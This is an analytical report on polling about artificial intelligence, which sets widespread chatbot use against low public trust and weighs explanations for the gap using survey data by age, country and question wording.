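# Using AI while distrusting it: what the gap reveals about public preferences

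## The gap between AI use and trust, and the explanations offered for it

Since ChatGPT's debut in 2022, AI chatbots have become everyday tools in the United States and much of the West, while public opinion of AI has stayed wary or worsened. In Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a national poll from March 2026, 51% of American adults had used AI to research a topic, up from 37% eleven months earlier. Only 21% thought they could trust its information most or almost all of the time, a share that had barely changed. *Americans and AI 2026*, a Pew Research Center survey (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), found that 49% use chatbots and that 40% expect AI to be bad for society over the next twenty years, against 16% who expect it to be good. *Key findings on public attitudes towards AI* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025) found a similar gap across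 47 countries, where 66% of people use AI regularly and 46% are willing to trust it. In the advanced economies, 58% use it regularly and 39% are willing to trust it.

The usage figures suggest that the public wants AI, but a good part of the public tells pollsters it would rather have less. A company that trains its models on users' choices and a legislature that follows the polls could both claim to serve the public while working toward different outcomes.

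### Use, trust and reliance

Some of the apparent contradiction arises because *use* can mean anything from trying AI once to using it daily. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* summarises a survey of 5,154 adults in the summer of 2026, which found that 72% of Americans have used at least one major AI tool and 27% use AI every day.

*Trust* is the belief that a system, or those who run it, will do what one counts on them to do. Trust always has an object, so a person can trust a chatbot's arithmetic and distrust its maker's handling of her data. *Reliance* is acting on a system's output, whether or not one trusts it. Someone who asks a chatbot for a restaurant and then ignores the answer has used it without relying on it. By contrast, Washington AI Network's *New Survey on AI of 1,500+ U.S. Adults Finds a Sharp Divide* (2026) reports that more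 than a quarter of Americans had acted on an AI answer in the past week without checking it.

Trust and reliance usually go together, but not always. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See) argues that trust guides reliance when a machine is too complex for its users to understand fully. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of 22 studies of people taking advice from AI, points out that someone may have little trust in a system and still have to rely on it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, people who monitor and constrain others may rely on them but do not trust them, because such reliance can lead to disappointment but not betrayal. On one view in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust*, people can rely on machinery but can trust only agents. That view leaves it unclear what respondents have in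 mind when a pollster asks whether they trust AI, and they may be thinking of the company behind it.

In economics, a *stated preference* is what people say they want or value, in a survey, an interview or a deliberation, and a *revealed preference* is what an observer infers they want from their choices. The two also differ outside AI. *Nudging to donate organs*, a paper on default rules for donation, mentions a study in which most consumers said they would stop buying a brand if its maker used child labour, but significantly fewer did so. Economists have traditionally trusted what people buy over what they say, reasoning that saying something commits a person to nothing.

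### When a choice shows what someone wants

*How are Preferences Revealed?* (Beshears, Choi and colleagues, 2008) argues that a purchase should not automatically be taken as evidence of what the buyer really prefers. It separates revealed preferences from normative preferences, which represent a person's actual interests. A child who picks chocolate ice cream over vanilla reveals both. A worker who puts all her retirement savings into her employer's shares probably does not, because her choice partly reflects confusion about risk. Workers on average mistakenly rate their employer's shares as less risky than a diversified fund.

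On their account, people's choices tend to diverge from their interests when they choose passively, face complex options, have little experience of the results, are steered by marketing, or face benefits and drawbacks that come at different times. These are mostly ways people fail to serve their own interests. With AI, people may also have no alternative, and the drawbacks of their choices may fall on someone else. Under a fuller test, a choice is therefore good evidence of a preference when the chooser knows the consequences, has a real alternative, would choose the same on reflection, and bears the drawbacks.

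People learn about consequences largely from feedback. Beshears and colleagues report that new credit-card holders pay four times as much in fees as experienced ones, and that each fee cuts the chance of paying the same fee the next month by a third. Someone who uses AI to draft a letter quickly finds out whether it reads well, but she may never find out where her data went or whether her own writing has got worse. Daily use also doesn't seem to teach people much about the technology. In the Rutgers survey, 82% of daily users said they understood the basics of how AI works, yet they judged only 49% of a dozen test statements correctly, compared with 48% for adults in general.

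A choice also reveals little about people's preferences when they have no acceptable alternative. *Stated patient preferences for overnight at-home diagnostic assessment of sleep disorders* makes this point about medicine, where researchers can observe choices only among the tests and treatments that patients can actually get. Similarly, if someone would rather have a chatbot that keeps no records, but no company offers one, her behavior won't reveal that preference. And if an employee could avoid AI only by resigning, her use of it is weak evidence that she wants it.

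It is harder to establish whether people would choose the same on reflection, because defaults affect what they choose. At four companies that Beshears and colleagues describe, between 25% and 43% of new employees had joined the retirement plan after six months when they had to sign up for it. When the company enrolled them automatically and let them opt out, between 86% and 96% were in the plan. The two groups are unlikely to have wanted such different things. Defaults, the order of options and the effort each option takes can all sway a choice, and together they are called *choice architecture*. Similarly, the fact that 60% of American adults in the Pew survey read AI summaries above their search results reveals fairly little about their preferences, since search engines show the summaries whether or not users ask for them.

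People's preferences can also change as a task gets closer. Beshears and colleagues use a model in which people give anything in the future less weight than what happens today, here half as much. With their numbers, a student who writes an essay herself puts in 4 units of effort on the day and gains 6 units of skill afterwards. A week ahead, both are in the future, so she halves both and plans to write it (−2 + 3 = +1). On the day, the effort counts in full (−4 + 3 = −1), so she gives the job to a chatbot. Her two preferences conflict, and a log of her chatbot use would record only the second.

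People may not always have a settled preference that they could discover by reflecting. Their choices shift systematically with features of the situation that have no bearing on anyone's welfare, which *Debiasing or regularisation?* treats as one of the biggest problems in behavioural economics. People may even construct a preference at the moment of choosing, which *Experimentally Revealed Stochastic Preferences for Multicomponent Choice Options* describes as still under debate. This is a serious caveat for a technology as new as the chatbot, and there might be more than one answer to what a user would choose on reflection.

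The condition about costs matters most where one person's use makes life worse for others. A jobseeker who sends out a hundred AI-written applications improves her own chances and reduces those of other applicants. Even if her choice is informed, free and considered, it shows only what she wants when other people bear part of the harm. If enough jobseekers do the same, they end up in a *collective trap*, in which each uses the product because others do, though many would prefer that nobody used it.

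This doesn't make the survey answer right by default. Beshears and colleagues argue only that self-reports should have "some standing" alongside choices. They cite figures showing that 70% of American smokers want to quit, and it would be strange to ignore that wish because they still smoke. They also suggest that economists should give more weight to choices people feel confident about. That is harder to apply to AI, because a user may doubt a chatbot's information and still be confident that she is right to use it.

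### Four explanations that take the gap at face value

*Resignation* means going along with something unwanted because resisting seems useless. It is one explanation for the privacy paradox, the finding that people who say they value privacy often give away personal data for little in return. Siebold, Witschas and Mühlhoff (2026), in *When the Future Feels Foreclosed*, apply the idea to young people who encounter AI as "an inevitable and overpowering force". On this explanation, the stated opinion is genuine, but the choice is poor evidence of what the user wants because she sees no real alternative. If she wrongly believes that an opt-out doesn't work, her continued use still doesn't show that she likes the product.

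*Situational pressure* covers reasons to use AI that come from employers, schools or other people's use rather than from liking it. People under this pressure face a real penalty for refusing. In the Rutgers survey, 31% of employed adults said their job requires AI, and Katherine Ognyanova, a coauthor of the report, said people adopt it because it is "useful, convenient or expected of us". Like resignation, pressure violates the condition about alternatives, but it can also violate the one about costs, because when the pressure comes from rivals or classmates who already use AI, each new user adds to it.

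Others explain the gap by saying that the stated distrust is a *weak attitude*, meaning that people barely hold it, that it shifts with question wording and that it predicts little behaviour. For example, someone who has given AI little thought may base her answer to a pollster on last week's headlines. If all four conditions on her choices hold, her use is a better guide to her preferences than her answer is. Some evidence suggests that distrust goes deeper than this. *Over 40% of people are limiting AI use*, a King's College London report on a British survey, found that the most common reason people chose for limiting their use was concern about data privacy, security and compliance. An opinion that changes behaviour is not weak, although the survey again relies on people's own accounts of what they do.

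According to the *rational trade-off* explanation, people can reasonably use AI heavily while trusting it little. Suppose a job takes *T* minutes by hand, a chatbot gets it right with probability *p*, and checking the result takes *c* minutes and always catches a mistake. Trying the chatbot first then takes *c* + (1 − *p*)*T* minutes on average, which is less than *T* whenever *c* is less than *pT*. A user who expects the chatbot to be right only half the time should still try it on a twenty-minute job if she can check the answer in under ten minutes. The argument fails when she cannot check the answer, or when a missed mistake would do far more harm than wasting time.

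A comparison of Denmark and Romania partly fits this explanation. In 2025, 48.4% of Danes and 17.8% of Romanians had used generative AI in the previous three months, yet Romanians trusted AI slightly more, at 4.1 against 3.8 on a seven-point scale. *Uneven Use, Similar Trust?* (Lucau, George-Voicu and Christensen, 2026) finds the difference in use more consistent with digital skills and with opportunities at work and in education than with trust. But the comparison is fragile. In the survey that supplied the trust scores, more Romanians than Danes reported regular or semi-regular use of AI in general (62% against 57%). National averages also cannot show whether the Danes who use AI are the ones who trust it.

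### Two ways the gap could dissolve

The figures on AI use and distrust may describe different people, in which case nobody would be inconsistent. NORC's *AI Adoption Report* (2026) lends this some support, with 80% of daily users expressing at least some trust in AI's information, compared with 20% of people who never use it. But this can't explain the whole gap. In the Quinnipiac poll, 51% of adults use AI for research and 21% mostly trust it. Even if everyone who mostly trusts AI also used it for research, 30% of adults would still be using it for research without trusting it most of the time.

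The other possibility is that the questions about use and trust concern different things. Surveys set different thresholds for trust. NORC found that half of adults have "some" or "a lot" of trust in AI's information, more than double Quinnipiac's 21%, and a person who trusts a fallible tool "only some of the time" may just be describing it accurately. Surveys also ask about trust in different things. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) reports that 27% trust businesses to use AI responsibly, which is a judgement about businesses. In all 47 countries that Gillespie and colleagues studied, people trusted the technical ability of AI systems more than their safety or their effect on society. Fewer than one in ten Americans in the Rutgers survey would let AI make the final decision on a loan or a parole case without human supervision, but someone with that view could still use a chatbot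 to edit an email.

### What each explanation predicts

| Explanation | Where the fault lies | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Resignation | The choice: users see no real alternative | Users would leave, or share less, if they had a way out that they believed would work |
| Situational pressure | The choice: refusing carries a penalty, or others bear the cost | Use falls when an employer or school drops its demands, or when other users stop too |
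| Weak attitudes | The stated opinion | Answers shift with wording and over time, and predict little about later use |
| Rational trade-off | Neither | Users stay even with a good way out, and check more as the stakes rise |
| Different people | The comparison of national totals | Distrust sits mainly among people who use AI little or never |
| Different things | The comparison of unlike questions | The gap shrinks when both questions concern the same task and the same kind of trust |

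Some of these predictions overlap. Resigned and pressured users would both stop using AI under the right circumstances, but a resigned user should need only a working opt-out for herself, while a pressured user may stay until her colleagues can leave too. The weak-attitudes and rational trade-off explanations both predict that people will keep using AI, but only the trade-off explanation predicts that their distrust will hold steady when a pollster rewords the question. More than one explanation can also apply to the same person. An office worker might use AI at work because her manager insists and at home because it is handy, and give the same answer about trust in both places.

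## Population surveys: are the people who use AI the people who distrust it?

Comparing trust among users and non-users would show whether the people who use AI also distrust it, but pollsters often publish only the overall shares who use AI and who distrust it. Those shares still answer part of the question, because if they add up to more than 100%, some people must do both.

### The main surveys and their questions

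In March 2026, Quinnipiac University surveyed 1,397 American adults by phone, with a margin of error of 3.3 points. Interviewers read out eight activities, from researching a topic to companionship, and asked whether people had used AI tools for any of them. The share who volunteered that they had never used AI was 27%, down from 33% in April 2025. When asked how much of the time they thought they could trust information generated by AI, 3% said "almost all of the time", 18% "most of the time", 49% "only some of the time" and 27% "hardly ever".

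Gottfried and colleagues surveyed 5,119 members of Pew's standing panel in February 2026 and asked about chatbots specifically. They found that 49% use chatbots, including 24% who use them daily. The 2024 figure was 33%, but that year Pew asked whether people had *ever used* a chatbot, and asked only those who had heard of chatbots. The 2024 wording would have counted someone who tried ChatGPT once and gave up, so the change in wording probably doesn't explain the rise.

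Quinnipiac asks about trust in the information AI provides, while other surveys measure different attitudes. Since 2021, Pew has asked whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes people more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both. Pew Research Center (2026) put that question to 3,488 adults in late June 2026. Bentley University and Gallup ask whether AI does more harm than good. The 2025 study by Gillespie and colleagues, which covers 47 countries, measures whether people are willing to trust AI systems.

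### How large the overlap must be

In a group of 100 adults matching the Quinnipiac totals, about 73 have used AI and 27 have not. Of the 76 who trust its information only some of the time or hardly ever, at most 27 can be non-users, so at least 49 must be users. In general, if A% of people use AI and B% distrust it, the share who do both is at least A + B − 100% (or zero if that is negative) and at most the smaller of A% and B%, here 73%. The minimum drops from 49% to 45% if the 4% who gave no answer about use had never used AI.

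At a minimum, then, close to half of American adults have used AI and have limited trust in the information it gives them. But this minimum depends heavily on what counts as distrust. If only trusting AI "hardly ever" counts, it falls to 73 + 27 − 100 = 0. The true overlap would be zero only if the 27% who hardly ever trust AI were exactly the 27% who have never used it.

The poll's figures by generation make that unlikely. In Generation Z, which Quinnipiac defines as people born from 1997 to 2008, 16% have never used AI and 25% hardly ever trust its information. At least 8% of the generation must therefore have used AI and hardly ever trust it, even if the 1% who gave no answer are all non-users. This figure is rough because a single generation is a small sample. Under the looser definition of distrust, at least 55% of the generation have used AI and distrust it.

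Gillespie and colleagues asked about regular use, a stricter measure than having used AI once. In advanced economies, 58% of people report using AI regularly, and 61% are not willing to trust AI systems. At least 19% must therefore be in both groups, though some of them may be neutral rather than distrustful.

All these minimums assume that as many distrustful people as possible are non-users, which is the assumption most favourable to the "different people" explanation. Finding out how many users actually distrust AI requires a survey that reports trust separately for users and non-users.

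### Comparing users with non-users

Quinnipiac did not publish such a table, but Gallup did. Gallup and Microsoft are running a study that will eventually cover 140 countries, and Diego-Rosell's *AI Optimism Globally Widespread Despite Uneven Use* (2026) describes the first 37. Gallup interviewed about 1,000 people in each country between April and July 2026, according to Begeek's *IA : aux États-Unis, même les usagers quotidiens restent inquiets* (2026). Antipov's *Опрос Gallup показал разрыв между массовым использованием ИИ и страхом* (2026), a Russian news report, gives the American results by frequency of use.

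Among Americans who know of AI, 45% of daily users trust the accuracy of its information completely or to a great extent, compared with 26% of weekly users, 15% of those who use it less often and 8% of those who never have. NORC also found that daily users are four times as likely as never-users to have at least some trust. Surveys show a similar pattern for enthusiasm. In 2025 Google and the pollster Ipsos conducted 21,000 interviews in 21 countries, and 86% of heavy AI users said they were excited about it, compared with 69% of users overall and 29% of non-users. Google and Microsoft both sell AI, but NORC's similar finding makes it harder to attribute the pattern to the sponsor.

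Distrust is therefore more common among people who use AI little, as the "different people" explanation predicts. This also narrows the possible overlap between use and distrust in the Quinnipiac poll. If the two were unrelated, 73% of the 76% who distrust AI would be users, or about 55% of adults. Because users are more trusting than non-users, the real overlap should be smaller, but it cannot be below 49% (or 45%, allowing for the missing answers). By the same reasoning, between zero and 20% of adults have used AI and hardly ever trust it.

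Daily users trust AI more than other people do, but 55% of American daily users still lack strong trust in its accuracy. Combining Gallup's trust figures with Pew's figures on how often people use chatbots gives a rough estimate for all current users. The 24% of adults who use chatbots daily would include about 13% of all adults who use them without strong trust. Another 25% of adults use chatbots less often, and between 74% and 85% of them would lack strong trust, adding 19% to 21% of all adults. The total is about a third of American adults, or two in three chatbot users. The two surveys define use differently, so the estimate could easily be off by several points.

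Use is less closely tied to worry than to trust. In the United States, Gallup found that 68% of daily users worry about AI, compared with 80% of people who use it less often and 74% of people who never have. In Canada the figures are 54%, 72% and 69%. Among American daily users, 45% strongly trust AI's accuracy and 68% worry about AI, so at least 13% do both.

Not using AI is also weak evidence of distrust. In a survey by Gottfried and colleagues, six in ten Americans who don't use chatbots said lack of interest was a major reason, more than cited concerns about data privacy or accuracy. Roughly seven in ten said they were unlikely to start within a year. Many non-users seem to have no use for chatbots, whether or not they consider them reliable.

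### Young adults use AI most and expect the most harm

Age breaks the pattern. These are the shares of American adults in each group who use chatbots, and who expect AI to be bad or good for society over the next twenty years, from the February survey by Gottfried and colleagues:

| Group | Use chatbots | Expect AI to be bad for society | Expect AI to be good for society |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ages 18–29 | 66% | 48% | 14% |
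| Ages 30–49 | 61% | 39% | 17% |
| Ages 50–64 | 42% | 38% | 18% |
| Ages 65 and over | 23% | 35% | 15% |
| Lower income | 41% | 40% | 14% |
| Middle income | 49% | 42% | 16% |
| Upper income | 66% | 33% | 23% |

Of the three income groups, upper-income adults use chatbots most and are the most hopeful about AI. Asian adults, 70% of whom use chatbots, are even more hopeful, with 30% expecting AI to be good for society and 24% expecting it to be bad. (Pew's sample represents only Asian adults who speak English.) Adults under 30 use chatbots about as much as upper-income adults do but are the most pessimistic group in the table.

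Non-users alone can't explain why so few adults under 30 expect AI to be good for society. Only 14% of this age group expect it to be, while 66% use chatbots. Even if every young optimist were a user, optimists would make up only about a fifth of young users.

Part of the age difference comes from uncertainty, since 21% of people aged 65 and over said they weren't sure about AI's effect on society, compared with 8% of those under 30. Among people who gave a definite answer, the younger group is still more likely to expect harm (52% versus 44%), but the gap shrinks from 13 points to 8.

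Young people are pessimistic about AI even though they trust its answers more than older people do. In the Quinnipiac poll, 26% of Generation Z trust AI's information at least most of the time, compared with 15% of baby boomers and 6% of the generation before them. But Generation Z worries more about AI's effect on work, with 81% expecting it to reduce the number of jobs, compared with 66% of boomers. Gallup also found that the share of adults under 30 with at least some trust in businesses to use AI responsibly fell from 30% to 20% between 2025 and 2026, while the share with no trust at all rose from 29% to 41%.

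A similar split appears among people who say they know a great deal about AI. A quarter of them trust its information at least most of the time, roughly double the share among people who know hardly anything about it. But 50% of those who know a great deal are very concerned, compared with 31% of those who know hardly anything. People who are more familiar with AI seem to think better of the tool, though many are also more pessimistic about where it is heading.

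Young people were not always more pessimistic about AI than older people, and in most places they may still not be. Economics Observatory's *Who trusts AI* reports that in every country Pew surveyed in spring 2025, people aged 50 and over were more likely than those aged 18 to 34 to be concerned about AI. Even in the United States, the oldest adults are still slightly more likely than the youngest to say they are more concerned than excited. Young Americans stand out for their pessimism about what AI will do to society, which developed quickly.

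### American opinion soured in two steps

Pew Research Center's *Americans have grown more concerned about AI over time* gives the longest survey series. In 2021, 37% of American adults were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, and 18% were more excited than concerned. The concerned share was 38% in 2022, rose to 52% in 2023, and has stayed within two points of that since. In June 2026 it was 52%, and 9% were more excited than concerned.

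Americans' growing concern about AI has only partly coincided with their growing use of it. Most of the rise in concern came between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, and Gottfried and colleagues report that only 18% of adults had used ChatGPT in 2023. By 2026 they put the share at 44%, but the national level of concern had barely changed. Many people probably formed their view from news coverage or from what others told them before they had tried a chatbot.

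The overall share of concerned adults has held steady, but concern has moved in opposite directions in different age groups. Pew Research Center's *Young adults’ worry over AI continues to climb* reports that the concerned share of adults under 30 rose from 42% in 2023 to 55% in 2026, while among people aged 50 to 64 it fell from 59% to 47%. Over the last year, concern rose most among adults under 30, the only age group in which ChatGPT use did not also rise. This is weak evidence at best against the idea that using AI turns people against it, because the comparison combines two surveys with small samples in each age group.

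Americans' views on whether AI is harmful have recently become more negative again. In the Bentley-Gallup series, the share who believe AI does more harm than good fell from 40% in 2023 to 31% in 2025, then rose to 39% in 2026. Among adults under 30, it rose from 27% in 2024 to 47% in 2026. Quinnipiac found that the share expecting AI to do more harm than good in their own daily lives rose from 44% to 55% in eleven months. The share with no opinion fell from 18% to 11% over the same period, so people who previously had no opinion may account for much of the increase.

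Americans did not rate AI's abilities lower as they grew more pessimistic about its effects. Quinnipiac's trust figures hardly changed over the same eleven months. In the Bentley-Gallup survey, the share of people who said AI is worse than humans fell from its 2023 level by seven points for driving, six for giving financial advice and five for giving medical advice. People were coming to see AI as more capable while expecting less good from it, which makes sense if they fear losing work to it.

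### Why both patterns can hold

Frequent AI users can be the people in a country who trust AI most, even when the age group that uses it most is the most pessimistic about it. Both can be true because a pattern among individuals can differ from the pattern among age groups.

Chatbot users can be less pessimistic about AI than non-users within each age group, even if the age group with more users is more pessimistic overall. The following example uses Pew's totals but invents the split between users and non-users. Suppose that among adults under 30, 44% of chatbot users and 56% of non-users expect AI to harm society. With 66% using chatbots, the average is 0.66 × 44 + 0.34 × 56, or about 48%, which matches the survey. Suppose that among people aged 65 and over the shares are 28% and 37%. With 23% using chatbots, the average is about 35%, which also matches. In this example, something else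 about being young, such as looking for a first job, would be raising pessimism among both users and non-users.

Trends can mislead in a similar way. The first people to take up a technology are often its most enthusiastic supporters. As use spreads to more skeptical people, the average user becomes less enthusiastic even if nobody's opinion changes. Most of these polls draw a new sample each time, so their results can't show whether the mix of users has changed or existing users have become less enthusiastic.

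It is also unclear why frequent users trust AI more. Experience may build trust, or trust may lead people to use AI in the first place. Pablo Diego-Rosell, the Gallup scientist who wrote up the 37-country study, calls this "the biggest unanswered question" (Gault, *Americans Fear AI Will Make the World Worse, Love It Anyway*, 2026). A third factor could also produce both use and trust. Among Quinnipiac's respondents in households earning over $200,000, 72% have used AI for research and 32% trust its information at least most of the time, compared with 42% and 18% in households earning under $50,000. A well-paid office job might give people a reason to use AI and the skill to get good results from it. Disappointed users may also quit, which would raise average trust among the remaining users even if none of them came to trust AI more.

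In both the United States and Canada, occasional users of AI are slightly more worried than people who have never tried it, which fits poorly with the idea that each bit of experience calms people down. The differences are only six and three points in samples of about 1,000, so they could be due to chance. If they are real, trying AI may unsettle people before familiarity reassures them, or worried people who try it may hold back from using it more.

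AI use has risen while trust has stayed flat, but the rise is too small to show that experience does not build trust. NORC found that the share of Americans using AI daily in their personal lives rose from 14% to 21% between April and November 2025. Even if all the new daily users had never used AI before, and use caused the whole 37-point difference in strong trust that Gallup found between American daily users and never-users, strong trust would have risen by only about 2.6 points nationally (7% of 37). A poll with Quinnipiac's margin of error could easily miss a change that small. Surveys that follow the same people for years, or experiments that randomly give some people access to AI, would be a better test.

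How surveys define frequent use matters too. While designing its questions, Gallup found that people who use AI many times a day feel very differently about it from people who use it once a day, and it split daily use into two categories. Grouping them together as "daily users" may understate how different the heaviest users are.

### The worried West

Gallup calls its international result the "Paradox of the Worried West". Among people who know of AI, 74% in the United States worry about it, the highest share in the study, followed by the Netherlands (67%), Canada (64%), the United Kingdom (63%), New Zealand (61%), Ireland (60%) and Malta (57%). Antipov reports that on average 29% of people in these seven countries use AI daily, compared with 17% in the other thirty.

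Heavy use of AI doesn't go with worry in every country. Singapore has the highest daily use in the study, at 46%, and Begeek reports that 77% of Singaporeans who know of AI think it will help their country. In the United States, only 36% think so. Positive feelings about AI were more common than negative ones in 34 of the 37 countries; the exceptions were the United States, Egypt and Palestine. *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds* (Chalfant, 2026) reports that in 25 countries most people who know of AI expect it to improve their daily lives.

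Worry about AI also varies much more between countries than between users and non-users within them. Americans who use AI daily are less worried than other Americans, but 68% of them are still worried. In a typical country, only 41% of people who know of AI have any negative feeling about it. Whatever makes Americans uneasy affects frequent users as well as non-users.

How much a country uses AI is also a poor guide to how much it trusts AI. Danes are much more likely than Romanians to use generative AI, yet the two countries' trust scores are almost the same. Across the 47 countries in Gillespie and colleagues' study, 57% of people in emerging economies are willing to trust AI systems, against 39% in advanced ones. The Economics Observatory suggests several reasons why richer countries are more cautious. Their workers have more experience of information technology, so they may be more aware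 of its dangers, and they do more of the service work that generative AI can automate. Both reasons would also apply to Singapore, which is less cautious, so they can't be the whole explanation.

"Western" may not be the right label either. Diego-Rosell told Gault that worry about AI "appears to be a uniquely Western phenomenon", but said he had not yet seen results from Germany or France. Pew Research Center's *How People Around the World View AI*, a survey of 25 countries, found that roughly half of adults were more concerned than excited in the United States, Italy, Australia and Greece, and also in Brazil. Diego-Rosell suggests that where people already live with a lot of worry or stress, some of it may affect their answers about AI. That could help explain the results in Egypt and Palestine, and perhaps the United States, but Gallup's data can't separate feelings about AI from feelings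 about everything else.

People in countries that are generally positive about AI still have doubts about parts of it. More than half of people strongly trust the accuracy of AI's information in only four of Gallup's 37 countries (Israel, Vietnam, China and Nigeria). Lippert's *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth* (2026) reports that a separate Pew survey, also of 37 countries, found pessimism about jobs and economic inequality. Ipsos' *Global Attitudes on AI 2026* (2026) reports that excitement and nervousness are now nearly equal worldwide and that the same people often feel both. Gillespie and colleagues found that 68% of people are optimistic about AI and 61% are worried about it, so at least 29% must be both.

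## Tests of survey questions: how firm are opinions about AI?

Someone who tells a pollster that AI both excites and worries her may hold two firm opinions, or she may just be agreeing with each statement she is given. National totals look the same either way. According to the weak-attitude explanation, much of the distrust that polls record means little, because people make up their answers on the spot. Researchers can check this by rewording a question, asking the same people again months later, or asking people what they had in mind when they answered.

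### Why answers can be a poor guide to opinions, and opinions to acts

The idea that many survey answers have no opinion behind them goes back to the political scientist Philip Converse. In the late 1950s, American researchers asked the same people the same policy questions about two years apart. *The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics* (1964) reported that only about thirteen people in twenty took the same side both times, compared with ten in twenty expected by chance. Converse thought a typical question about government and private enterprise concerned something the respondent had "never thought about before and will never think about again" outside an interview.

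As a simple model, suppose everyone either has a settled opinion and repeats it, or flips a coin each time they are asked. If a share *s* of people have settled opinions, then *s* + (1 − *s*)/2 of them will be on the same side twice. Setting that equal to 0.65 gives *s* = 0.3, so seven people in ten would be flipping coins. Converse found steadier answers on jobs and race than on foreign aid, and party loyalty was steadier than any opinion on policy.

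John Zaller, another political scientist, gave a more generous account in a 1992 book. People hold many considerations for and against a policy, and their answer to a pollster depends on which ones are on their minds at the time, according to Wikisum's *Zaller and Feldman*, a summary of a related article. On this view, someone whose answers change can still have plenty of opinions. Zaller later conceded that the book had left out some opinions that are harder to shape, such as those of people who follow one issue closely or who consider how a policy affects their own group. An illustrator's view of AI might well be one of these harder-to-shape opinions.

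Even a firm attitude may be a poor predictor of what someone does. Ajzen and Fishbein (1977), in *Attitude-Behavior Relations*, reviewed the research and concluded that attitudes predict acts strongly only when the two match, at least in target and action. The two can also differ in context and time. Armitage and Christian give an example of a mismatch, using people's attitude to religion to predict whether they go to church. They also cite a 1937 study by Corey, who used a reliable scale to measure students' attitudes to cheating and found a correlation of only 0.02 with what the students did.

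Most polling on AI asks about something broader than the decisions people make when using it. A question about AI's effect on society over twenty years differs in target, action, context and time from a decision to have a chatbot tidy up an email this afternoon. If the answer doesn't predict the decision, that doesn't show the respondent's opinion is weak. So unless a poll asks about the act itself, only two of the three signs of a weak attitude are much use: answers that change with the question's wording and answers that change over time.

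### What people picture when a pollster says "AI"

Gallup tested its questions before starting its worldwide study. *How Gallup Developed Global Survey Questions About AI*, by Lau and Nugroho, describes interviews with 48 people in Colombia, India, South Africa and the United Kingdom in November and December 2025. These were cognitive interviews, in which the interviewer asks how each person understood a draft question and arrived at an answer.

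Participants generally took "AI" to mean chatbots, and often left out search tools, smart home devices and the predictive systems that businesses use. Some South Africans called every AI tool "ChatGPT". An abstract definition of AI confused people more than it helped, so Gallup's final version lists common uses and names particular tools. People who tell a pollster that they trust AI are therefore probably not thinking of the software that scores their loan applications.

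One draft question asked whether AI made people more hopeful or more worried about the future. Participants had more to say about it than about other general questions, but they objected to choosing between the two. An Indian participant was "70% hopeful and 30% worried". A South African was proud of ChatGPT, which he called his company's fifteenth employee, but he was also uneasy about jobs in his country and afraid that AI would kill people. A British participant worried more about jobs for people early in their careers than about personal effects. Gallup replaced the question with separate yes-or-no questions about each feeling.

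Zaller's account suggests how the forced choice would have affected the Indian participant's answers. Suppose one consideration comes to her mind in each interview, and it is hopeful with probability 0.7. She would then give the same answer in two interviews with probability 0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58, only slightly above the 0.5 expected if she had answered by flipping a coin. A pollster who saw only the two answers might conclude that she had no views, even though her views never changed.

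Many participants who didn't use AI also gave reasoned answers, which is weak evidence against the idea that non-users just repeat what they have heard. Lau and Nugroho call this encouraging but want more data, and 48 interviews can't establish how common such answers are among non-users.

People's opinions about AI may depend on which of its effects they have in mind. In October 2025, the research firm Second Raven asked 500 American adults whether AI products have more benefits than drawbacks, and then had an AI interviewer ask what they had been thinking about. Among those who had considered only effects on individuals, 62% agreed and 10% disagreed. Among the 36% who had considered society, 31% agreed and 39% disagreed. The firm published these results on its own blog, in *What Do People Really Think About AI?* It didn't randomly assign people to think about society, so people who already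 disliked AI may have been more likely to mention social harms when asked to explain their answers.

### Changing the question

Published polls differ in what they ask about and in whether they offer a middle answer. In *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, Roser (2026) compared five American surveys with random samples, including Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). All five had more negative than positive answers. The table below shows four of these, two other Pew questions, and one question from Ipsos' *Comparing U.S. and global attitudes toward AI*. The last column leaves out everyone who chose a middle answer or gave no opinion.

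| Survey (2026) and subject of the question | Negative | Positive | Middle answer offered | Negative share of those who took a side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gottfried and colleagues: effect on you personally | 31% | 23% | Yes | 57% |
| Quinnipiac University: harm or good in your day-to-day life | 55% | 34% | No | 62% |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center: effect on the United States | 39% | 18% | Yes | 68% |
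| Gottfried and colleagues: effect on society | 40% | 16% | Yes | 71% |
| Ipsos: effect on society today | 35% | 10% | Yes | 78% |
| Bentley-Gallup: more harm or more good | 39% | 9% | Yes | 81% |
| Pew Research Center: concerned or excited about AI's spread | 52% | 9% | Yes | 85% |

The share of Americans who are positive about AI ranges from 9% to 34% across surveys, depending on the question. Offering a middle answer seems to draw more people away from the positive side than from the negative side, which suggests that positive opinions are less firm. Roser also found that strong feelings are mostly negative. In an October survey by Ipsos, 17% called AI "extremely bad" for society and 2% called it "extremely good".

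Among people who took a side, the subject of the question seems to matter more than its format. The two questions about people's own lives had the least negative answers, at 57% and 62%, although only one of them offered a middle answer. Answers to the questions about the country or society were between 68% and 78% negative.

Comparing polls is an imprecise test because they differ in several ways at once. In a proper wording experiment, researchers randomly assign versions of a question. The Centre for the Governance of AI did this with 2,000 Americans in 2018, before chatbots were popular. People agreed equally strongly that the technology needs careful management whether the wording was "AI", "robots" or both. The researchers also detected no difference in answers to a question about job losses when they varied its time frame between ten, twenty and fifty years. About a quarter of people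 answered "don't know" to that question.

New arguments can change people's answers more than synonyms do. Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025), in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, showed 2,142 Americans messages about AI's environmental effects. Positive messages made people more optimistic, lowered their support for regulation and raised their support for subsidies to adopt the technology. This is some evidence that attitudes are weak, though fewer people had a settled view on this subject to begin with. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center surveys, 15% weren't sure how AI would affect the environment, against 7% for jobs. Changing one's mind after learning something new may also be sensible rather than a sign of a weak attitude.

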